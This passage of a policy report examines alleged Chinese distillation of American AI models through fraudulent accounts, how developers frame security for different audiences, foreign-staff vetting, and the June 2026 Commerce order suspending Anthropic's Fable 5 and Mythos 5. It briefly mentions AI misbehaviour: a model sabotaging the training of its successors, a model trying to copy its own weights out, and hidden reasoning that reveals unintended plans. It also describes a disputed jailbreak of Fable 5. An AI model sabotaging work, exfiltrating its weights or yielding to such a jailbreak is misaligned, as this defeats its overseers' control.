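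Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers, and he seems to have been right about its immediate effect. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If so, the campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send, so a usage limit per customer would hardly have slowed it.

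On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published their joint advisory, the government's most detailed public account, which named six companies. The table combines the agencies' claims, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, with Anthropic's counts.

| Company | What the agencies say it took | When, according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
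|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Outputs of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, for its Kimi models | From mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Outputs of Claude and GPT-5, for its Qwen models | Late 2025 | 28.8 million, in a separate campaign in spring 2026 |
| MiniMax | Step-by-step reasoning and data for reinforcement learning | No date reported | Over 13 million |
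| StepFun | Reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No count reported |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | No count reported |

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," which falls well short of saying that Beijing ordered them. Mahmood describes a single Chinese campaign, which would require more coordination than the agencies claimed to have found. The agencies also gave the public no way to tell their own findings from what the companies had told them, so the advisory may be less independent of Anthropic and OpenAI than it appears.

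China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. This argument defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fake accounts. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. They told American officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment when the advisory appeared.

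The best evidence that doesn't come from an accuser is in the same Straits Times article, by Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe universities and companies using OpenAI's models and other American tools to produce training data for Qwen and other Chinese systems. They also describe Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. They show that the practice is widespread and fairly open, but they mostly concern small models for particular tasks and don't confirm the number of exchanges or fake accounts that Anthropic alleges.

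### How much the Chinese companies gained

The counts of exchanges measure effort and are a poor guide to results. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples to pass on the reasoning of its R1 model to smaller models. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would be a useful supplement at most, while Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million would be 36 times the number of examples DeepSeek used. But developers discard many of the answers they collect, and some of the traffic may have come from the resellers' other customers. Anthropic may also have missed other campaigns.

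Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that people are wrong to treat this progress as evidence that chip export controls have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls, competes with the companies it accuses, and uses such claims when it lobbies. The claims may still be true, and only a developer can see its own traffic. But Anthropic's estimate of how much of a rival's progress came from copying deserves more skepticism than its count of fraudulent accounts.

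The White House made its accusation against Moonshot in July, after the company released its strong Kimi K3 model. Transformer, a newsletter that favors strict chip controls, pointed out that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. In September, the agencies added that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had acquired by distillation. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show how good the model would have been without the data.

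Chinese developers mostly complain about chips. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Neither company would be likely to admit that it relied on American models' outputs, so their silence on distillation is weak evidence about whether they use it. Their statements suggest that chips would still limit them even if distillation continued freely.

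If American developers block most distillation and Chinese models then fall further behind, copying probably mattered a great deal. But Washington announced new chip restrictions in November, while the crackdown on distillation was under way, so it will be hard to tell which caused any delay.

### What would stop the copying

Weight security would have stopped none of these distillation campaigns, so politicians who cite the distillation figures as a reason to guard the weights are using evidence of one kind of copying to justify spending on preventing another. The figures do support stricter customer checks, closer monitoring and better cooperation between developers, but these measures burden different people than weight security does.

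Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns, shares technical evidence with competitors and cloud providers, and is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which distillers often exploited. The stricter checks will also apply to some outside researchers who look for dangerous flaws in the models, work that safety advocates want more people to do.

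The three agencies went further and suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Such mistakes could be common. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them held by distillers, and its system catches 90 percent of the distillers but wrongly flags one honest account in 200. It would catch 22,500 distillers and give worse answers to nearly 50,000 honest customers.

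Developers can also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable to distillers. This does hawks no harm, but it may set safety advocates back considerably, because outsiders want to read the same reasoning to learn whether a model is planning something its developer did not intend.

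## How AI developers describe security to different audiences

The companies that report distillation also lobby Washington, and their descriptions of theft vary from document to document. A frontier developer may discuss theft in its public safety framework, in notices to customers, and in letters to Congress and the White House. If the company is consistent, its safety framework should cover the same thieves the company warns politicians about.

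### The thieves Anthropic promises to stop

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out four levels of dangerous AI ability in the version that took effect in July. For each level, it lists Anthropic's own plans and, separately, the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

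| What the model can do | Whom industry-wide security should stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves | Keep or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3; no guarantee against attackers who adapt |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded and well-staffed groups, which probably requires about SL4 on RAND's scale | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers |
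| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | The model itself | Public reports on what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them |
| Replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Teams backed by leading states, employees with full access (including the chief executive), and the model itself; again about SL4 | Experimental security projects; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats; no guarantee |

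Anthropic thinks a model that could replace weapons experts would probably call for SL4 everywhere, but it promises only ASL-3 or better for itself. ASL-3 comes from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy and is much weaker than SL4. According to a summary in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, it covers theft by non-state attackers. It left out state programs that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2025 change that also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders recruited by a state.

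The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under this standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the protections are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The standard probably covered someone as clumsy as Linwei Ding, but it excluded an engineer recruited by Chinese intelligence, so Anthropic did not claim to stop the kind of thief hawks fear most.

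Even the industry-wide recommendation may fall short. Anthropic wants developers to show that teams backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, and suggests that this would take about SL4. But RAND designed SL4 to withstand a state's routine operations, and a model that could replace a whole research staff would surely be a top priority. Anthropic does allow for stronger security, since it says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers.

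One of Anthropic's promises depends directly on preventing theft. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but the promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A thief who gave a competitor the same model could therefore release Anthropic from its promise to wait, which fits the safety advocates' argument about races.

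Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more ambitious. In it, Anthropic says it is funding unconventional security research because it may "at some point in the future, be targets of the world's best-resourced attackers." Mahmood, by contrast, thinks the Chinese state is attacking now. Anthropic also aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not firm commitments.

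Other companies' promises are mostly vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 percent. These scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and cover all catastrophic risks, not just theft. But the paper also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to hold them to a promise about any particular thief.

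### Anthropic on China

Anthropic's table of thresholds describes attackers by their resources and never by nationality, but its policy for customers does distinguish between countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced in September that Anthropic would no longer serve companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not sell, such as China. The ban applies wherever the company operates and includes any firm more than half owned by companies based in those countries. Until then, Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

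Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. It feared that they would build tools for hostile militaries, distill its models, and use them to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. The last concern is as much about commerce as security. In the same notice, Anthropic called for strong export controls, faster energy projects for American data centers, and testing of models for capabilities relevant to national security. Export controls would limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, but the other two measures would do little about theft.

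The policy and the notice differ in substance as well as wording. In the safety policy, Anthropic says that developers and others bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The customer ban excludes companies based on who owns them, however they behave. These positions are compatible for now because no such regime covers China. If Washington and Beijing agreed on one, the positions would conflict, and Anthropic would have to decide whether it objects to a Chinese developer's conduct or to its government.

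Anthropic's 2026 reports on distillation follow the style of the customer notice, naming Chinese companies and defending export controls. But Anthropic doesn't always write about China when it addresses Washington. The Advanced AI Framework it sent lawmakers in June 2026 defines a "critical safety incident" to include any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights and any malicious change to them (Anthropic, 2026). This definition covers theft by an American criminal as well as by a Chinese spy. Anthropic also proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

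### OpenAI on China and on safety

OpenAI's language has varied more. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House a 15-page response to its request for proposals for a national AI plan. He began by quoting President Trump on America's "global dominance" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In a passage on exporting American AI, he mentioned weight theft as one of the risks to data centers in allied countries and suggested rules on cybersecurity, weight security and staff. He also asked for classified intelligence about threats, including Chinese economic espionage.

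Most of Lehane's requests were about other things. He wanted Congress to override state AI laws because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. These included laws "that focus on frontier model security," such as California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. He also asked for legal protection for training on copyrighted works, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not rely on fair use. He requested faster permits and supported loans, tax credits and government guarantees for building data centers.

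In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about DeepSeek, giving the subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" (Mahmood). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (Bloomberg, in Taipei Times, 2026). The letter also mentioned possible attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies. OpenAI was therefore offering the hawks a safety argument as well as a commercial one. The foundation was more interested in the Chinese military. It treated the letter as evidence that China used distillation to get around chip controls, and asked for more money and staff for the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

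The White House has used both of the companies' arguments. In his April memorandum, according to ASIS International, Kratsios warned that distillers could sell seemingly comparable models for a fraction of the cost and could strip out security protections. He had other sources, so the companies may not have persuaded him.

Three months after the letter about DeepSeek, Lehane (2026) asked congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute," a reserve of chips, data centers and power that the government could use to run the best AI models. He compared it to the country's emergency oil reserve. This later letter is about national security throughout, but he referred to "adversaries" without naming China and did not mention theft.

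In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces it with comments for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. In the blueprint, OpenAI stresses cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development. It wants a government center to test the most capable models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Developers would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights.

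The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Text and reader | Threat | Harm stressed | What the company wants from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy, for the public, 2026 | Attackers ranked by resources; insiders; the model | Mass-casualty weapons, sabotage, sudden shifts in power | Outside oversight of all frontier developers, with similar rules across countries |
| Anthropic's notice to customers, 2025 | Companies under Chinese or similar control | Military use, distillation, unfair competition | Export controls, energy projects, national-security testing |
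| Anthropic's framework for lawmakers, 2026 | Anyone who steals or maliciously alters weights | Significant death, injury or damage | Power to block or reverse releases |
| Lehane's submission to the White House for OpenAI, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party | Loss of the American lead | Relief from state laws, fair use, export controls, financing, threat intelligence |
| OpenAI's letter to the House China committee, 2026 | DeepSeek | Free-riding, evaded safeguards | Reported mainly as a warning |
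| Lehane's letter to congressional leaders for OpenAI, 2026 | Unnamed adversaries and criminals | Government defenders without the best AI | A reserve of computing power |
| OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, 2026 | Misuse, loss of control, self-improving AI | Severe risks to security and public safety | Tests without a veto, duties to protect weights, one national law, export controls |

Google and xAI have also complained about distillation. Just Security reports that Google's threat intelligence group documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models and said such attacks had increased over the preceding year. Mahmood told the House committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distillation. Four competitors are unlikely to have invented the same problem, although they all gain if the government treats it as urgent.

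### One concern or a useful argument

On a charitable reading, these companies have one concern and explain it in terms each audience cares about. A theft by China could lead to a race, a weapon or a lost market, and a letter to a committee on China will naturally start with China. On a cynical reading, the companies use national security arguments, which work in Washington, to get money, protection from rivals and lighter regulation.

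The customer ban is the best evidence for the charitable view. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions and was the first such public move by a major American AI company. It was also consistent with the earlier statements of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that he had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success. But the ban also made it harder for competitors to distill Claude, so giving up part of that revenue may have made business sense.

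Anthropic's request for a government veto over releases is also hard to explain as a bid for lighter regulation. The thresholds in its proposal include spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would exempt most startups. That weakens the case for another possible motive, which is that a large company might welcome strict rules its smaller rivals can't afford.

OpenAI's documents offer more support for a cynical reading. In 2025 Lehane asked Congress to override state laws on the grounds that they helped China. In 2026 OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, but its stated reasons were now that the most serious risks are national and that developers need certainty. Its argument for export controls also changed, from protecting America's lead in 2025 to calling the country's advantage in computing "a frontier safety strategy"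 in 2026. Because the requests stayed the same while the reasons changed with the audience, OpenAI probably wanted these policies before it chose its reasons for them.

OpenAI also came to accept more regulation. Its 2025 scheme was entirely voluntary, while the blueprint includes compulsory tests, yearly audits and penalties. By then California, New York and Illinois had their own laws or bills, so a voluntary scheme had less chance of replacing them. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks or about what Congress would accept, and the blueprint would read much the same either way.

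The requests also differ in detail. The blueprint's proposed duty to secure weights is a single sentence that doesn't specify a level of attacker or a deadline, so a developer could claim to meet it with either SL2 or SL5. When Lehane wrote about electricity in 2025, he listed the gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that the government should order manufacturers to deliver first. Three months later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025), OpenAI was using competition with China to argue for more power and a stronger grid. These electricity requests would help OpenAI even without any threat of theft.

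Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, suspected OpenAI of preparing the ground for government guarantees for the AI industry, and asked when it would seek or accept public financial support. The 2025 submission partly supports her suspicion. In it, Lehane endorsed guarantees, though he presented them as ideas the administration had already proposed. A reserve of government computing power would also create a large new customer for companies that build AI models. But the government may well need the reserve, so the proposal could serve both the national interest and OpenAI's.

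Khan finds other commercial advantages in the blueprint. OpenAI wants legal certainty for developers that share safety information, which she reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Sharing technical signs of a cyberattack has precedents, but competitors who discuss testing methods and release practices could also agree to compete less. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using models that have not undergone a recognized evaluation. She considers this reasonable at face value, but until such evaluations are widely available, it could restrict the government to a short list of established companies.

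Overall, the cynical view explains OpenAI's list of requests better than a fear of theft does. The charitable view explains more of what Anthropic has written, although Anthropic's support for export controls fits both views. Both can be true at once, because a company that sincerely believes it must stay ahead of China will also want cheap power and fewer rules, and will easily believe that the country needs them.

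### What the wording leaves open

The audience often determines what a developer writes about. Moolenaar opened a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI. Almost anyone who writes to that committee will discuss China, so doing so is weak evidence of whether a company is sincere. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and that a sincere company would mention China to the committee 95 percent of the time while an opportunistic one always would. A letter about China should then lower the observer's estimate of sincerity only from 50 to 49 percent.

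Two documents from the same company could also differ because different people wrote them, as easily as because of a strategy. Lehane, whose job is to deal with governments, signed both the 2025 submission and the 2026 letter on computing power. Other staff presumably write most of a safety framework, and they may sincerely hold a different view of the danger.

Published texts also leave out what companies say in private. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI began raising distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about a year before the letter to the committee. The concern therefore predates the letter, though private complaints to officials can also be lobbying.

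Outsiders also cannot check everything a company says about its defenses. Anthropic removes some material from the public version of its roadmap, partly to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Both are good reasons, but a company with poor security could give the same ones.

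## Foreign-national staff: the dispute and the June 2026 test

Outsiders also don't know how many foreign nationals have access to a developer's weights. In April 2026, two Republican senators asked nine companies about Chinese nationals. Their question follows from RAND's high scores for attacks through people. A company can check its employees' nationalities but can't tell which of them a foreign intelligence service has recruited, so discussions of insiders quickly turn to nationality.

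Excluding Chinese nationals is a tempting shortcut because China can pressure its citizens abroad through their relatives at home, but American developers depend heavily on researchers from China. Hawks have to decide whether a talented Chinese researcher is more dangerous inside an American company or at a competitor in Beijing. Safety advocates fear theft on behalf of any country or group, so a rule against one nationality would address less of their concern, and it would probably exclude some people who work on safety.

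### Where the researchers come from

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a July 2023 brief from CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner and Lohn work. CSET combined three lists of 100 researchers, those with the most papers, the most citations and the highest h-index (a measure that combines the two), into one list of 217, of whom 50 came from China. But the papers dated from 2010 to 2021, about 74 percent of the researchers held university posts while they published, and most were late in their careers or had retired. The brief is therefore better evidence about eminent professors than about the people who train frontier models today.

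The think tank MacroPolo sorted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their first degrees. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in 2019, 27 percent of those at American institutions had studied in China and 31 percent in the United States. By 2022, 38 percent had studied in China and 37 percent in the United States, according to *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* (VnExpress).

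These shares cover only researchers working in the United States. Worldwide, 47 percent of the 2022 authors had first degrees from China, according to Brookings. The two populations are easy to confuse. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites MacroPolo for a share of 38 percent among authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences, which matches MacroPolo's 2022 figure for researchers working in the United States and is lower than its worldwide figure for that year.

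There is little evidence from inside the companies. A November 2025 New York Times report, reposted by Low (2025), describes the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. These star recruits are not a fair sample of a company's staff, but they suggest that the best-paid researchers are similar in origin to those in the conference data.

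None of these figures counts foreign nationals. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years, while MacroPolo counts a Chinese national who went to college in California as American. Only the companies know what share of their researchers a nationality rule would affect, and it could be well below 38 percent.

Most of the Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions, 87 were still at one six years later, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. Hawks on either side can cite this result, since it shows both that America keeps most of the people it attracts and that a single returning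 researcher can build a serious competitor.

Recruitment looks weaker. Chinese institutions' share of the NeurIPS authors rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, describes the contest for these researchers as largely zero-sum, so that each Chinese-born researcher who comes to America is one fewer for China. On that view, even someone concerned only with competition should hesitate to turn them away.

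### The case for exclusion

On 13 January 2026, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories. The laboratories are central to the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for American dominance in AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the senators wanted the ban to cover every site, all information and all technology. As many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access in recent years, and the senators thought hundreds or thousands more worked there as permanent residents.

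The senators gave three reasons why vetting would not be enough. The number of people to vet could overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff. Screeners could not reliably tell who belonged to the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 98 million members. And Beijing could compel even a scientist with no ties to the government to hand over what he had learned.

The last reason is the most serious. A background check covers a person's past, but someone may threaten his parents after he passes it. Repeated checks would help only if he reported the threat or began to behave differently. But the senators also wrote that Chinese nationals at the laboratories "will turn everything they know over to the CCP," as if this were certain. Elsewhere they call it a possibility. The national laboratories also have a history that AI companies lack. In the 1990s Chinese spies obtained secrets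 about all the deployed American nuclear warheads, according to the CIA.

On 29 April, Senators Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and two smaller developers, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, how that number had changed, and which roles, if any, it closed to them. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gives the text.

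Grassley and Banks didn't ask for a ban, and several of their nine questions would suit a safety advocate equally well. They asked how many people of any nationality had privileged access to the weights. They also asked whether a company would tell the government if one of its models tried to copy its own weights out, which is the danger Thiergart worries about.

Their evidence supports a nationality rule less well than it may seem to. They cited the case of Linwei Ding, a permanent resident whose espionage convictions a judge has since overturned. They also cited an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure. If so, the ministry will also approach American citizens whose parents live in Shanghai. A nationality rule would not cover those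 citizens, and it would be illegal to base the rule on ancestry instead.

How much a company reduces the risk of theft by removing Chinese nationals' access depends on how much more likely they are than other staff to pass the weights to Beijing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people can reach the weights and 20 of them are Chinese nationals. If each Chinese national is ten times as likely as anyone else to pass on the weights, removing all 20 cuts the risk by 71 percent. If they are only twice as likely, it cuts the risk by 33 percent. Reducing the number of people with access from 100 to 25, with the same mix of nationalities, cuts the risk by 75 percent in both cases.

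The 75 people who lost access could still work with the model through software that does not expose the weights, as RAND recommends. The example also makes the ban look more effective than it would be, because a spy agency that found no Chinese nationals with access would presumably try to recruit someone else. A company worried about insider theft should therefore reduce the number of people with access before it considers their nationality. Excluding people by nationality makes more sense for protecting methods, which more people need to know.

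### Contacts and conduct

The main alternative to exclusion is to examine each person's activities and contacts. Just Security models this approach on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern military technology. Under one ITAR provision, nationality alone does not bar a person from access, and certain organizations may share technical data with foreign employees they have screened for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern. Such contacts include regular travel to the country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

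This approach covers people whom a nationality rule misses, such as a citizen with undisclosed payments from a Chinese company. It would also clear a Chinese national who left as a child and has no connections there. But a strict reviewer could exclude much the same people as a ban would, because almost anyone with parents in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals and probably travels there. How much the results differ from a ban's depends on how the reviewer weighs an ordinary family visit against a hidden business interest.

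A contacts test would not satisfy Cotton, because a person with an innocent record may still come under pressure later. But it lets a company ask about that pressure in advance and assign someone with close family in China to work with the model's answers but not its weights.

### The order of 12 June

According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had also considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, but that industry resistance kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed such a bar on one company.

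The order covered Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had safeguards that block most help with hacking, while Mythos went to a limited set of customers with some of those safeguards lifted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick required a license before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees.

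#### The reason for the order

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The reported trigger was a way around Fable's safeguards, not a theft or a suspected spy. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously.

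Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read the research, denied that it was a jailbreak. She called the order "an own goal" for national defense, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

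If the concern was that hackers could get around Fable's safeguards, restricting Anthropic's staff did little to address it. Employees who develop and test a model often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public one, so they have less need for a jailbreak.

#### Shutdown and withdrawal

Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The White House had given executives less than 90 minutes' notice, according to NDTV, citing The New York Times. Managers' explanations to staff changed several times. Some employees first heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw.

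Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the rule became general policy, developing leading models might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them at every large developer.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that he made no such exemption for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, without a license, but still needed one for Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

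Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on rules for future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also added a safeguard that blocks the disputed technique. None of these reported conditions concerned employee vetting. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement.

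### Who objected, and to what

Most critics complained about the procedure or the effect on customers. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and whether he had skipped a required public notice (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They did not mention Anthropic's employees. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

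Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed other agencies had not reviewed it and said no such review was necessary. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government. He was describing export controls as a way to make developers cooperate, which has little to do with preventing espionage by their employees.

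Five Democratic senators did raise the staff issue in the U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, asking what the administration would do to avoid cutting off foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk." One of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, joined Banks the following month in sponsoring the bill on protecting weights at Pentagon suppliers. They could both support requiring companies to report how they prevent theft, even though Banks had wanted to know how many Chinese nationals could access the weights and Gillibrand wanted to keep trustworthy foreigners at work.

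Two outside critics considered the order from the hawks' point of view. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to favor selling advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. Ball, who opposed the order, also guessed that some people who fear AI, perhaps including some of Anthropic's own staff, would welcome it because it might slow development. But Anthropic, the best-known company associated with AI safety, opposed the order.

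Companies may have had more objections than the record shows. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reports that industry representatives were reluctant to press the White House for answers for fear of coming under export controls themselves.

### What the episode tested

The order was a poor test of the rule against foreign staff that Cotton and others have in mind, even though it suddenly imposed such a rule on one developer while its competitors carried on as before. Anthropic shut down because it could not sort hundreds of millions of customers by nationality within hours. A rule about staff alone would be far easier to apply, because a company already holds immigration records for its employees.

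The order's effects are also hard to measure. Foreign employees were barred from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18, but they still had Anthropic's older models, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the research lost. Two weeks is too short for people to resign and move their families to another country, and many would have waited to see whether the order lasted, so Marcus's prediction remains untested.

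Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before it restored public access, with no reported change in how the company vetted them. Officials who really believed those employees were a channel to Chinese military intelligence would have exempted them last. More likely, the staff restriction was a by-product of the legal instrument, and officials dropped it once they saw its effect.

As a defense against theft, the order also covered the wrong people. It applied to foreign employees who only typed questions into the model and could not have copied the weights, but not to permanent residents, because the export rules do not count them as foreign persons. Linwei Ding, a permanent resident, could have kept his access.

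### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Lutnick's authority extended to employees in San Francisco because of the deemed-export rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the same controlled file to a British engineer and a Chinese engineer is legally an export to Britain and an export to China.

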